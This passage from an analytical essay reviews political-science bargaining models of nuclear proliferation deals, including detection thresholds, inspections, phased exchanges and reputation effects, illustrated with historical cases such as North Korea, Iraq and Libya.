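Depending on luck, the same circumstances can lead to very different outcomes. A builder may succeed before its opponent expects it, as the Soviet Union did with its program of 1945 to 1949. The opponent may discover dangerous progress and strike, as Israel did when it attacked reactors in Iraq and Syria. Good news may defuse a crisis, as in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war over Iraq's suspected programs until inspectors found them rudimentary. War may also start on suspicion alone, but the example offered for this, Egypt's supposed attack on Israel in the 1960s, is weak because Israel struck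 first in 1967.

A deal is harder to reach in this model than in Spaniel's. Because building costs nothing, an agreement saves nothing unless it avoids a war. An opponent that would never attack may still be able to offer enough to stop the program, but it does better by offering less and accepting a nuclear-armed rival later. In an extension where building is costly, deals are easier to enforce, but war becomes more likely when there is no deal.

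Even when the opponent would attack, the builder may cheat. Let h be the chance that a second-stage program succeeds in a given year, and t the chance that the opponent detects cheating. Let C be the yearly cost of war to both sides together, and S the power shift the bomb would cause. A deal can hold only if

(h + t(1 − h))C ≥ hS.

The left-hand side is the most the builder can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose the bomb would lower the opponent's chance of victory by 0.3 and the two sides would lose 0.06 a year in a war. If the program has a 10 percent chance of success each year, the opponent needs to detect cheating 44 percent of the time. The required detection rate rises to 71 percent if the annual chance of success is 15 percent, and to 100 percent if it is 20 percent. With an even faster program, even perfect inspections would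 not be enough to sustain the deal.

The prospect of better terms later can also undermine an early deal, because a state may start a program partly to win concessions for stopping it.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, warn that policies meant to delay programs or improve monitoring may encourage states to build. Spaniel finds that obstacles help, but his finding depends on the two sides being able to make a deal. Bas and Coe's published model leaves out negotiated deals, as Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) notes. In that model, a slower program makes the opponent more willing to wait, and the builder may use the extra time to finish. Coe and Bas found in the earlier chapter that better intelligence always helps to sustain a deal. It is risky when there is no deal and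 the opponent delays an attack in the hope of learning more.

All these models assume that governments judge the evidence correctly. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders often overstate how precise their information is, especially if they have no combat experience or have shut diplomats out of the assessment. Such leaders might attack sooner than Bas and Coe's cautious observer. Uncertainty about future shifts in power, by contrast, may make war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities, and war occurs less often than in models where states know the shifts in advance.

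### Prestige, domestic politics and beliefs

In the models, the bomb is a source of bargaining power, but governments can want it for other reasons. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) adds domestic politics and national standing to the usual explanation, security. Security explains well why some states held back. Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." In other cases the motives are hard to separate. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) disputes the common view that Pakistan had no prestige motive and France had no security motive.

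A larger payment can make up for lost prestige only within narrow limits. In the running example, the paying state will give up at most 0.45 a year. If owning the bomb also brings the capable builder prestige worth 0.1 a year, the least it will accept rises from 0.39 to 0.49. The paying state won't pay that much, because its rival's prestige does it no harm and so doesn't raise its limit. Recognition or a larger role in international bodies might be easier for the paying state to give than money, and might be worth more to a government that wants standing.

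The domestic political effect of a concession depends more on who receives it than on its size. Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders whose power rests on foreign trade and investment have reason to avoid the bomb, while leaders who depend on a closed economy have less to lose by pursuing it. More trade could win over the first group but threaten the second, whose supporters profit from protection from foreign competition. Nuclear technology is a risky concession to either group. Fuhrmann finds in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that civilian nuclear aid makes states more likely to start weapons programs, which he attributes to the expertise and nuclear bureaucracy it creates. A bigger reactor deal could therefore strengthen officials who want a bomb.

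Concessions are least likely to work when a leader's convictions drive the weapons program. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), traces the decision to build to leaders who combine fear of a foreign enemy with great pride in their own nation. Such a leader may see a generous offer from that enemy as a trick or an insult. Hymans thinks these leaders are rare, which would help explain why so few of the states that could build the bomb have done so.

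## What stops either side from taking the gain and breaking the deal?

Either side of a nuclear deal may later gain by breaking it. Some measures that hold one side to its promise also give the other more reason to break its own.

### What holds the builder back

In the running example, a single payment in advance gives the builder a reason to break the deal. The extra 0.19 a year that the builder gets for holding back is worth about 1.9 today. If the paying state hands over the 1.9 at once and gives 0.2 a year from then on, the builder gets 3.9 in total if it keeps the deal and 5.6 if it takes the money and builds.

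Yearly payments deter the builder only if it expects cheating to end them, so the paying state must be able to notice the work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, calculate how good its detection must be. In their model, a year's work on the weapon costs the builder k and succeeds with probability λ. If the work fails, the paying state still detects it with probability τ. With d as the discount factor, a deal can hold only if

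d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

S is the surplus the deal leaves after each side has received as much as it would get without one. G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than without a deal. Both cover all future years. The left-hand side is the most the builder can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. The builder loses its reward if it finishes the weapon, which then becomes visible, or if it fails and gets caught.

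Suppose a war is worth 0.6 a year to the paying state and 0.3 to the builder, and the weapon would raise the builder's value to 0.5. A year's work on the weapon costs 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and d is 0.9. The paying state then needs at least a 76 percent chance of detecting the work. If the chance of success is 15 percent, a 35 percent chance of detection is enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a country with more nuclear skill to need closer monitoring. They also expect a limit of a hundred warheads to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more.

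Detection deters the builder only if the paying state will punish the violation. Ending the payments is a believable punishment because it saves the paying state money. A government that has paid everything in advance has no payments left to end, and it may not be willing to fight instead.

### Why the paying state may stop paying

Spaniel gives two reasons why deals fail. The first is that the state making concessions will stop once its rival can no longer build weapons. In the running example, stopping would raise the conceding state's share of the prize from 0.61 to 0.8.

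Partial disarmament has a smaller effect of the same kind. If dismantling some plants doubles the cost of building the weapon from 1 to 2, the payment needed for restraint falls from 0.39 to 0.28. A paying state that insists on thorough dismantling therefore also removes its own reason to pay.

The builder can anticipate this. Suppose it will lose its ability to build next year, and the paying state cannot attack. If it waits, it can expect 0.2 a year from next year on, which is worth 1.8 today. If it builds now, it pays 1 and gets 0.5 a year from next year on, for a net value of 3.5 today. It keeps this year's payment either way, so no payment this year would persuade it to wait. A demand for rapid and complete disarmament can therefore give a government a reason to build immediately.

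### When the paying state will soon be able to attack

A builder can face the same problem even if it keeps all its plants. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a paying state that can't credibly threaten to attack now but will be able to later, for instance because it has just fought an exhausting war. His argument has four steps:

1. If the paying state could never attack, the two sides could reach a deal, because it would have to keep paying for restraint.
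2. Once it recovers, the threat of attack will stop the builder without any payment, so it will have no reason to continue the concessions.
3. It can't bind itself now to keep paying after it recovers, even though both sides would gain if it could.
4. The builder therefore expects the concessions to end, and it builds the weapon while it can do so safely.

In the running example, suppose the conceding state would lose 0.4 by fighting a war this year, while it is exhausted, but only 0.1 from next year on. From next year, the threat of attack would hold the builder to 0.2. The builder therefore faces the same choice as a state about to lose its plants, and it builds now. It then averages 0.35 and the conceding state averages 0.55. Both would have done better with a split of 0.39 for the builder and 0.61 for the conceding state.

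If both sides know the date of recovery, delaying it doesn't help. In the last year before the recovery, the builder will build no matter what it receives, so the paying state will give it nothing. The builder knows this a year earlier, when building at once is worth 3.5 to it and waiting until the last year is worth only 3.15 (0.9 times 3.5). It therefore builds without waiting, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

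An uncertain date leaves more room for a deal. If the paying state has a 5 percent chance of recovering each year, the price of restraint rises from 0.39 to 0.49. At 10 percent it is 0.60. The paying state will accept these prices because it expects to stop paying when it recovers. Above about 24 percent a year, even the entire prize would not be enough to stop the builder. (These figures come from the simple version of the game, not from Spaniel.)

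Spaniel's historical example is the Soviet bomb of 1949. After the Second World War, the United States was too weary to start another war to prevent it, but Moscow worried that this weariness would fade. In 1945 Churchill had commissioned a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet forces, but his advisers judged it infeasible. The Soviet Union had suffered far heavier losses than the United States, but its exhaustion mattered less because it could finish a bomb without fighting anyone. The case fits the argument, but it doesn't show how much the fear of a later attack mattered, because Stalin had ample reason to want a bomb once the United States had one.

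### The assurance dilemma

A builder may also fear punishment after it has complied. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make a threat more believable make its promise not to punish compliance less believable. He disputes the usual theory that a government won't punish compliance because sanctions and air strikes are a burden it has no reason to bear once it has got its way.

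A government that wants tougher sanctions may need votes in its legislature and help from its allies. Each new partner makes the threat stronger, but may have its own demands and refuse to lift its sanctions when the others are satisfied. A military build-up also makes the threat stronger, but the target can't tell whether the troops are there to support the negotiations or to invade. Compliance can also be dangerous, because a state that admits to secret work may reveal more than its opponents knew, and they may respond with new demands.

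South Africa's white-minority government faced sanctions over apartheid as well as pressure over its nuclear program. According to Pauly, its leaders concluded in the 1970s and 1980s that conceding on the nuclear issue would bring no relief, because the sanctions over apartheid would continue. Saddam Hussein reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but it never gave a full account of its past work. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

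Pauly recommends tying a separate punishment to each demand, so that a state gets some relief for each one it meets. The threatening state should also show that it can restrain allies and legislators who might punish the target anyway. It should tell the target in private what it already knows, so that the target has less to lose by confessing. Britain and the United States did this with Libya before it gave up its program in 2003.

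Between 18 and 31 percent of American threats have succeeded, by the counts Pauly cites. Weak assurances may partly explain why most failed, but the rates alone don't show this, since governments often use threats to demand things the target badly wants to keep. His case studies are better evidence because they draw on records of what the targets' leaders believed. But they cover only four countries, and states have used threats of sanctions or force against nuclear programs at least 21 times. Pauly also accepts that a promise not to punish a state that complies need not be fully believable. A state will accept a bigger risk of being punished after complying if defiance would bring something much worse.

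In Spaniel's model, too, more military power makes the stronger state's promises harder to believe. The builder fears that the paying state will become strong enough to stop paying, while Pauly's targets fear punishment by a state that is already strong.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the builder and the state offering concessions could always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether the builder was arming. However great the temptation to cheat, the builder would admit enough inspectors to make cheating pointless. This matters for Debs and Monteiro's account of war under uncertainty, because a builder could end the uncertainty by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why builders so often refuse inspections.

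Their explanation is that inspectors learn about more than compliance. A visit to a military base can show how to attack it, and an inspection team may include spies who recruit informers or help to organise a coup. A deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter the builder from cheating, but not so much that the paying state would rather use the information to attack than keep the deal.

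In the illustration above, the paying state needs a 76 percent chance of detection. By Coe and Vaynman's formulas, the builder must also expect at least 0.33 a year, or it will expel the inspectors and start building. Suppose inspections that intrusive would raise the value of a war to the paying state from 0.60 to 0.65 a year. Adding the builder's 0.33 gives 0.98, so a prize of 1 can satisfy both sides. If the inspections would instead raise the value of war to 0.70, the total is 1.03, and no division of the prize can keep both sides in the deal.

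The severity of this problem depends on what inspectors need to see. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large and few, and they make fissile material slowly, so inspectors can monitor them without touring army bases. Turning the material into a bomb takes much less space, and a government can disguise the work as conventional explosives testing. Verifying a ban on this work would require inspecting many military sites. Secretive governments also have more to lose from any inspection, because inspectors may discover corruption or dissent as well as weapons.

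Coe and Vaynman use this argument to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programs by 1996. The United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow, and he believed it would use what the inspectors found. American officials remembered how much Iraq had hidden before. They had learned of some concealed work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, relying almost entirely on presumption.

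Pauly attributes the same obstruction to Saddam's belief that sanctions would stay in place whatever he did. Both explanations may be right, but they imply different remedies. A credible offer to lift sanctions would have addressed that belief but not Saddam's fear of a coup.

Arms limits between great powers also fit the theory. Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but reached no similar agreements on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases include arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending better inspections could have saved. Other scholars blame domestic opponents of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents gain influence because governments won't accept inspections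 strict enough to satisfy them.

### When a change of government opens the way

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman asks when rivals agree despite these problems. She has identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She finds that political upheaval in a rival country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes an agreement more likely, even if nobody knows whether the new leaders will be more cooperative.

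Suppose a state gains 1 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 3 if the rival cheats undetected. Strict inspections reduce the gain to 0.8, because they are expensive and expose secrets, but cut the loss to 0.5. If the state thinks its rival has only a 10 percent chance of complying, it will refuse the deal with or without inspections. If a change of leadership raises its estimate to 50 percent, it will still refuse the deal without inspections, because it would lose 1 on average. With inspections, it would gain 0.15 on average, so it can take the risk.

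Upheaval has a milder effect between states that already trust each other. They may replace an informal understanding with a written agreement that requires little more than regular reports.

Vaynman's argument implies that, in a nuclear bargain, a state can offer concessions before it is sure of its rival's intentions. But the argument only explains why states sign agreements, and a deal made possible by one change of government may not survive the next.

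### Making the promises easier to keep

**Phased exchange** limits what either side can lose at once. In the running example, full dismantling would cost the builder about 1.9 in lost future payments. The two sides could divide the work into ten steps, with the paying state giving about 0.19 for each step and continuing the yearly payments for whatever ability remained. One-off payments suit these steps because each buys the destruction of something the builder can't quickly replace. Phasing protects both promises until the last step, when whichever side moves second can keep what it has received and give nothing back. Either side can also stop halfway, and the Agreed Framework with North Korea broke down even though it was phased.

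A builder that retains some latency, meaning the capacity to produce weapons, can resume work if the concessions stop, which gives the other state a reason to keep its promise. But the plants the builder keeps also let it cheat faster, so the other state needs better inspections. Pauly cites work by Tristan Volpe, who argues that a state can bargain well when it has enough latency to make its threat believable, but not so much that nobody believes its promise to stop.

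**Payments that are hard to reverse**, such as a finished power plant or cash in the builder's own bank, protect the builder if the paying state changes its mind. They make the builder's promise less secure, for the same reason a single advance payment does. They also don't stop a stronger state from attacking later. Pauly similarly objects that side payments in general do nothing about the target's reasons for suspicion.

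**Third-party guarantors** can in principle support both promises. Outside powers have helped to end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's safety, but no higher authority can do the same for states. A guarantor may also give way to the stronger side. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five detained Americans. The money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its release, and Iran freed the prisoners. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. A guarantor can also become the threat, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine.

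**Legislative ratification** makes the paying state's promise more durable, because a new leader would have to abandon a commitment the legislature approved. The United States could leave the Iran deal more easily in 2018 because the Senate had never ratified it. But ratification doesn't prevent withdrawal. In 2019 the United States left a missile treaty with Russia that the Senate had approved in 1988. A legislature can also make sanctions relief harder to deliver. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, which made a president's promise to lift them less believable. Ratification by the paying state also doesn't stop the builder from cheating.

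**Automatic return of sanctions** strengthens the builder's promise, because the builder knows that cheating will bring punishment even if the other governments would prefer to ignore it or can't agree on a response. But if a single hostile government can trigger the sanctions without evidence, the builder may expect them whatever it does, which is the fear that Pauly describes. Requiring a finding by independent inspectors would reduce that risk but slow the response. The builder could ask for a matching right to resume its nuclear work if the payments stop, but this would protect it only if it had kept the plants.

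## When in a program's life can a deal be made, and at what price?

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe conclude that a deal to stop a weapons program is most likely when the program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to a bomb, and unlikely in between. A late deal requires larger concessions than an early one.

### Why a deal needs a conflict to avoid

Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if a costly conflict would occur without one. The builder must get more from the deal than it would without one, or it will cheat. The state making concessions must get at least as much as it would without a deal, or it won't offer one. Both conditions can hold only if going without a deal would destroy something of value. In their 2012 chapter, only war does this. In the 2018 version, sanctions do too, because they hurt both the state that imposes them and its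 target.

This appears to contradict Spaniel, in whose model a state offers concessions only when it would not attack, but the 2012 chapter drops two of his assumptions: that building weapons is expensive and that the state offering concessions always sees it happen. Without the first, a deal saves nothing unless it avoids a war. Without the second, that state may have to offer concessions as well as threaten an attack. Real programs are both expensive and secret. So the claim that deals require a looming conflict is too strong for a very expensive program, but it's a better guide when a state already has most of the plants it needs.

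### Early, late and in between

In Bas and Coe's theory, the threat of sanctions enforces an early deal and the threat of immediate attack enforces a late one. The example below shows how there can be a period in between when neither threat is enough to enforce a deal. It uses the cheating condition from the 2012 chapter and adds sanctions. The numbers are not Bas and Coe's.

The prize is again worth 1 a year, and next year's payments count for 0.9 of this year's. The paying state would win a war with probability 0.9 if the builder has no bomb and 0.6 if it has one. Each side loses 0.03 a year from war, so war is worth 0.07 a year to an unarmed builder. Under sanctions, the builder loses 0.015 a year and the paying state loses 0.005 for as long as the program runs. The paying state has a 70 percent chance of detecting a year's cheating. The model represents a program's progress by its chance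 of producing a bomb within a year.

| Chance of a bomb within a year | What happens without a deal | Least the builder will accept each year | Most the paying state will give each year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Sanctions | 0.078 | 0.087 | Deal |
| 5% | Sanctions | 0.123 | 0.118 | No deal |
| 10% | Attack | 0.111 | 0.130 | Deal |
| 20% | Attack | 0.149 | 0.130 | No deal |

At 2 percent, cheating would probably achieve little for years, so the fear of mild sanctions is enough to deter the builder. At 5 percent, cheating is more tempting and sanctions are no longer enough. The builder wouldn't believe a threat of attack either, because the state offering concessions would rather live with the risk of a bomb than fight. At about 6 percent, attacking becomes that state's best option. From then on, the builder has much more to lose by cheating, and the other state will concede more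 to avoid a war.

This also explains why a late deal has a higher price. A builder with a 10 percent chance of success gives up more by stopping than one with a 2 percent chance, so it needs 0.111 a year instead of 0.078. The harsher threat makes the builder's promise believable at a price the paying state can accept, but it doesn't remove that difference.

Better inspections can narrow the gap. With a 96 percent chance of detecting cheating, the paying state could make a deal even at 5 percent, so Bas and Coe call deals in the middle less likely but still possible. A deal can also come too late, as in the last row, because a builder this close to a bomb has too much to gain from one more year of secret work.

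Coe and Bas point out in their chapter that military preparations can make a deal possible or prevent one. If a war cost each side half as much in this example, the paying state would be ready to attack at 5 percent, and a deal would become possible there. At 10 percent the deal would collapse, because the paying state was already willing to attack and the lower cost of war would only make the punishment for cheating milder. Missile defences also have mixed effects, since making a rival's bomb less useful reduces the rival's temptation to cheat but makes the other side less willing to fight over the bomb.

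### How a generous late offer spoils an early one

Bas and Coe find that a builder that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and keep working. In the example, the builder accepts an early deal worth 0.08 a year, builds in secret anyway, and gets caught when its chance of success has reached 10 percent. If the paying state attacks, the builder's payoff falls to 0.07. If the paying state offers a late deal instead, the payoff rises to 0.11, so the builder gains from getting caught.

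The paying state would like to rule this out by announcing early that it will attack an advanced program rather than bargain over it. But the builder knows that when the time comes, a late deal will be better for both sides than war.

The late deal does not have the same weakness. If the paying state caught the builder cheating on a late deal and started the deal again, the builder would have every reason to cheat again. Because the paying state would gain nothing by forgiving the violation, the builder can believe that an attack would follow. Forgiving an earlier violation does not encourage cheating on a late deal, because the builder still expects the paying state to enforce that deal. In the 2012 chapter, a paying state has a reason to punish early cheating to its own detriment only if it cares about later dealings, with other states or with the same one.

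The state offering concessions also can't easily tell whether a government wants the bomb or started its program mainly to trade it away, since either kind of government would refuse an early offer and keep building.

### The historical test

Bas and Coe report that the record of deals over states' nuclear programs supports their predictions. The United States threatened North Korea with war during a crisis in 1993 and signed the Agreed Framework with it the next year, which looks like a late deal under their theory. The deal with Libya looks more like an early one. According to Coe's chapter with Bas, Washington never threatened Libya with war over its program, and Libya's reward for giving the program up in 2003 was relief from sanctions.

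The same chapter gives reasons to be cautious about any such test. There have been few nuclear weapons programs, and in the chapter's model much of what happens to each is due to luck. Many statistical studies enlarge the sample by counting every year of every program as a separate case. Coe and Bas call this deeply flawed, because what a government does in one year depends heavily on what happened in earlier ones. They recommend collecting data on when each program passed its technical milestones and when its opponents learned of them, though governments have strong incentives to hide both.

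The theory also depends on how close to a bomb the state offering concessions believed its rival to be, and that belief may have been far from the truth. A historian who classifies programs by their actual progress could put a deal in the wrong group. Knowing that a deal was made might also lead a historian to assume that the program had looked close to success.

### Volpe's case for bargaining early

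Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines when latency is most useful to a state seeking concessions. In *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Volpe argues that the more a state does to make its threat to build convincing, the harder it is for that state to convince anyone that it will stop.

He places the best moment at the point where a state first acquires enrichment or reprocessing technology. Before that, it can't make the material for a bomb, so its threat carries little weight. Afterwards its threat grows stronger but its bargaining position gets worse, for two reasons:

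- A state with a short breakout time has to do more to make its promise believable. It might accept limits on its plants, let a third party mediate, or take other steps to build confidence, and each of these costs more as the program grows.
- A mature program is hard to turn around, because past decisions increasingly commit the state to continuing.

Some states that bargain over their weapons programs did not plan to when they started. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes determined builders that negotiate because outside pressure or technical trouble forces them to, hoping to avoid an attack, ease sanctions or protect their plants. A state offering concessions has good reason to doubt such a builder's promise.

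Volpe supports his argument with three countries that bargained with the United States. In the 1960s Japan played up the prospect of going nuclear while it sought the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. Japan had little latency and was willing to promise restraint. The promise also had support at home, because the governing coalitions came to depend politically on staying non-nuclear. North Korea was likewise willing to give assurances in 1994, when its program was less advanced. Washington also knew that the regime's survival depended for a time on the energy the Agreed Framework supplied. By 2007 North Korea was reluctant to disable its program. For years, rivalry between factions undermined the Iranian government's ability to keep promises. Volpe nevertheless finds that Iran could reassure others despite its advanced program, if it was willing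 to make large sacrifices at the start for modest rewards. His later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), adds a chapter on West Germany.

These cases show how the trade-off works, but they are weaker evidence about timing. Volpe looks for episodes in which a government clearly chose to use its technology as a bargaining chip, so his cases don't show how often such attempts succeed at each stage. Japan was also an ally, and the United States could reward its restraint by continuing to protect it. The United States also had reasons to return Okinawa apart from any fear of a Japanese bomb. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so in 2007 it was being asked to give up a weapon it already had, a much larger demand than the freeze of 1994.

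### A higher price or a weaker hand?

Bas and Coe say builders get larger concessions in deals made late in a program, while Volpe says a builder's bargaining advantage falls after it acquires the key technology. Much of this disagreement arises because they measure different things. Bas and Coe compare what builders receive in the deals that get made. Volpe estimates what a builder can expect to gain from threatening to build weapons, after subtracting what it must do to be believed and allowing for the chance of getting nothing.

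Both could easily be right. Suppose six in ten early threats win a concession worth 10, and two in ten late threats win one worth 20. The average early attempt then yields 6 and the average late attempt only 4, even though late deals are worth twice as much. If a late builder has to dismantle expensive plants to get its 20, its net gain is smaller still. Volpe reads Iran as a case of high initial costs and modest rewards, which suggests that such losses matter in practice.

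The two accounts also agree that deals are difficult when a program is on the verge of success. In the 2012 chapter, even perfect inspections can't sustain a deal if the program is fast enough. Volpe similarly argues that a state with a very short breakout time struggles to make a believable promise.

Volpe thinks bargaining works best when a state first learns to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Bas and Coe's theory conflicts with this if the state offering concessions is alarmed but not yet ready to attack, because this stage would then fall in the middle period, when deals are unpromising. If that state would attack as soon as it saw an enrichment plant, the stage would count as late, and both accounts would predict deals. Much depends on which state is offering the concessions, since Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq while the United States has tolerated enrichment in several friendly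 countries.

Bas and Coe's theory also has difficulty explaining deals between allies. Nobody expected the United States to attack Japan in the 1960s, but Volpe counts the return of Okinawa as a concession that Japan won with its nuclear latency. The theory fits this case only if "costly conflict" includes damage to an alliance, which would also have hurt both sides. But the term would then cover almost any serious quarrel, and the claim that deals require costly conflict would be hard to refute.

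To settle the matter, researchers would need a list of attempted nuclear bargains, including the failures. For each one, they would need to know how close to a bomb the state making the offer thought the builder was, what it offered, and what the builder would have had to give up. Records of failed late negotiations would be especially useful. They would favour Bas and Coe if builders walked away because they expected a better offer later, and Volpe if the states making the offers walked away because they didn't believe the builder would stop. Following one country through several rounds of talks would hold many things constant, but each broken agreement gives both sides a new reason for distrust, which could make a late deal harder even if the program had not advanced.

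## Does paying one state invite others to threaten to build?

Critics of nuclear bargains call paying a rival not to build a bomb blackmail, and warn that it will bring more demands. The rival may ask for more, and other states that learn of the payment, including some that never wanted a bomb, may start programs so that someone will pay them to stop.

The first danger depends mainly on the design of the deal. In Spaniel's model the builder receives concessions every year, so a demand for larger ones is believable only if something has changed. In the running example, the concession needed to prevent building rises from 0.28 to 0.39 if the cost of building falls from 2 to 1, so a builder that quietly improves its plants can credibly demand more. It may also have learned from the first round that the other state would have conceded as much as 0.45. North Korea, which made new demands after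 several agreements, is the usual example. Limits on the plants, checked by inspectors, make such demands less likely.

The second danger is harder to manage, because no clause in a deal with one country binds the others.

### Why a state can't simply arm and wait for an offer

Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, examine whether a state can gain by arming in order to be bought off. In their game, the potential builder secretly decides whether to arm. The paying state doesn't know whether the builder has armed or how much the builder wants the weapon. It then either attacks or offers concessions in return for disarmament it can verify. A "motivated" builder values the weapon and would be dangerous with it, while a "normal" builder gets nothing from keeping it and threatens nobody.

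The table gives the payoffs. The builder loses k if it arms and b if it is attacked, but having weapons during an attack is worth g to it, and g is larger than k. The paying state offers x. It loses a<sub>1</sub> if it attacks an armed builder and a<sub>0</sub> if it attacks an unarmed one. A motivated builder values its weapon at v, and the paying state loses w if the builder keeps the weapon. The values of 0.3 and 0.1 for a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>0</sub> come from Benson and Wen's example, and the other numbers are for illustration.

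| Outcome | Paying state | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an armed builder | 1 − a<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 | g − k − b = 0.05 |
| Attack on an unarmed builder | 1 − a<sub>0</sub> = 0.9 | −b = −0.1 |
| An armed builder accepts 0.2 | 1 − x = 0.8 | x − k = 0.15 |
| An unarmed builder accepts 0.2 | 1 − x = 0.8 | x = 0.2 |
| A motivated builder keeps its weapon | 1 − w = 0.4 | v − k = 0.15 |
| No weapon, attack or payment | 1 | 0 |

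Benson and Wen prove that if both sides act predictably, the paying state never makes a payment. Suppose it were certain to offer 0.2. The builder could collect that with or without a weapon, so it would stay unarmed and save the 0.05. But if the paying state knew its rival was unarmed, it would have nothing to buy and would offer nothing. A motivated builder would then arm, since keeping the weapon is worth 0.15 to it.

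A state may make concessions if it is unsure whether the builder has armed. In one equilibrium of the example, with an even chance that the builder is motivated, the builder arms half the time, and the other state attacks a quarter of the time and otherwise offers 0.2. The risk of attack makes a weapon worth exactly what it costs (a quarter of 0.2), so the builder is indifferent between arming and not arming. The other state gets 0.8 on average whether it attacks or makes the offer.

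A normal builder profits from this doubt. If the paying state could recognise it, it would get nothing. Because it can't, the builder averages 0.125, even after allowing for the attacks. This is the imitation that critics fear, but the model also limits it in two ways. An attack that cost the builder more than 0.6 would leave it worse off than if nobody had suspected it. And the offers depend on most suspicions being well founded. They continue only if

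v ≤ pw,

where p is the chance that the builder is motivated. In the example, p must be at least a third. At 30 percent the paying state still attacks sometimes but never pays, and at 20 percent it does neither. If many normal states pretended to be dangerous, they would spoil the trick for one another.

Benson and Wen compare North Korea with India and Israel. In the 1990s the United States offered inducements to North Korea and apparently none to India, although American intelligence believed that India already had material for 20 to 25 weapons. They argue that Washington worried less about an Indian bomb and that India would have taken large concessions to dissuade. On their account, being able to build a bomb isn't enough to win an offer. But they infer Washington's level of worry and each country's desire for the bomb partly from what happened, so the three cases illustrate their model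 more than they test it. The model is also a game that ends after one offer, so it leaves out later claimants who see what the first one gets.

### What a refusal teaches the next claimant

Economists first studied this kind of audience in markets. Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* describes the theory that an established firm may start a ruinous price war with one competitor to keep others out. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed why this can be rational. If everyone knew that a price war would lose the firm money, nobody would expect it to fight the last possible competitor, because there would be no one left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last would then deter nobody either, and so on back to the first. But if competitors suspect even slightly that the firm likes to fight, it can gain by fighting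 early to strengthen that suspicion.

The running example shows what such a reputation might be worth to a paying state. Suppose the first claimant really is a capable builder. Refusing it and letting it arm leaves the paying state 0.06 a year worse off than buying it off. Giving in to a later claimant that is only bluffing would leave the paying state 0.19 a year worse off. So it is worth refusing the first claimant if this has at least a one-in-three chance of preventing a single later bluff. A state that expects many claimants should be stricter still.

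But this argument only partly applies to nuclear programs. A competitor that expects a price war stays out of the market, but a capable builder that expects no payment builds. In the example, building gives it 0.35 on average, compared with 0.2 for giving up. A reputation for refusing therefore discourages only states that want the payment. To discourage states that want the bomb as well, the paying state needs a reputation for attacking. Attacking the first builder leaves the paying state 0.11 a year worse off than paying would, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than half of one later claim on average. The calculation leaves out the neighbours of a builder that was refused, who may want weapons of their own once it has the bomb.

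### Evidence from separatist movements

There have been too few nuclear programs to show whether governments act this way, but the political scientist Barbara Walter has studied governments that face several ethnic groups seeking self-rule. Using data on every separatist movement between 1956 and 2002, *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a group if the country had many other ethnic groups and if the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one group were also significantly less likely to face a second or third challenge. Her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, adds laboratory experiments with undergraduates and case studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. She interprets Jakarta's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to Indonesia's other minorities.

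Other researchers dispute both the pattern and its cause. A study by Erika Forsberg of the years after the Cold War, cited by Bormann and Savun, found that groups were no more likely to take up arms after others nearby had won concessions. Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, argues that governments choose between force and concessions according to how secession would affect their external security, because losing territory shifts power suddenly toward their rivals. Selection could also explain the pattern, since a government strong enough to refuse one group may face fewer later challenges because of its strength, even if the refusal deterred no one.

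Bormann and Savun think earlier studies disagree because they mix territorial concessions that governments grant after fighting with those they grant in peacetime. Using data on ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013, they find that only the concessions granted after fighting are followed by new rebellions. The groups that rebel are those with neither self-rule nor a share in the central government.

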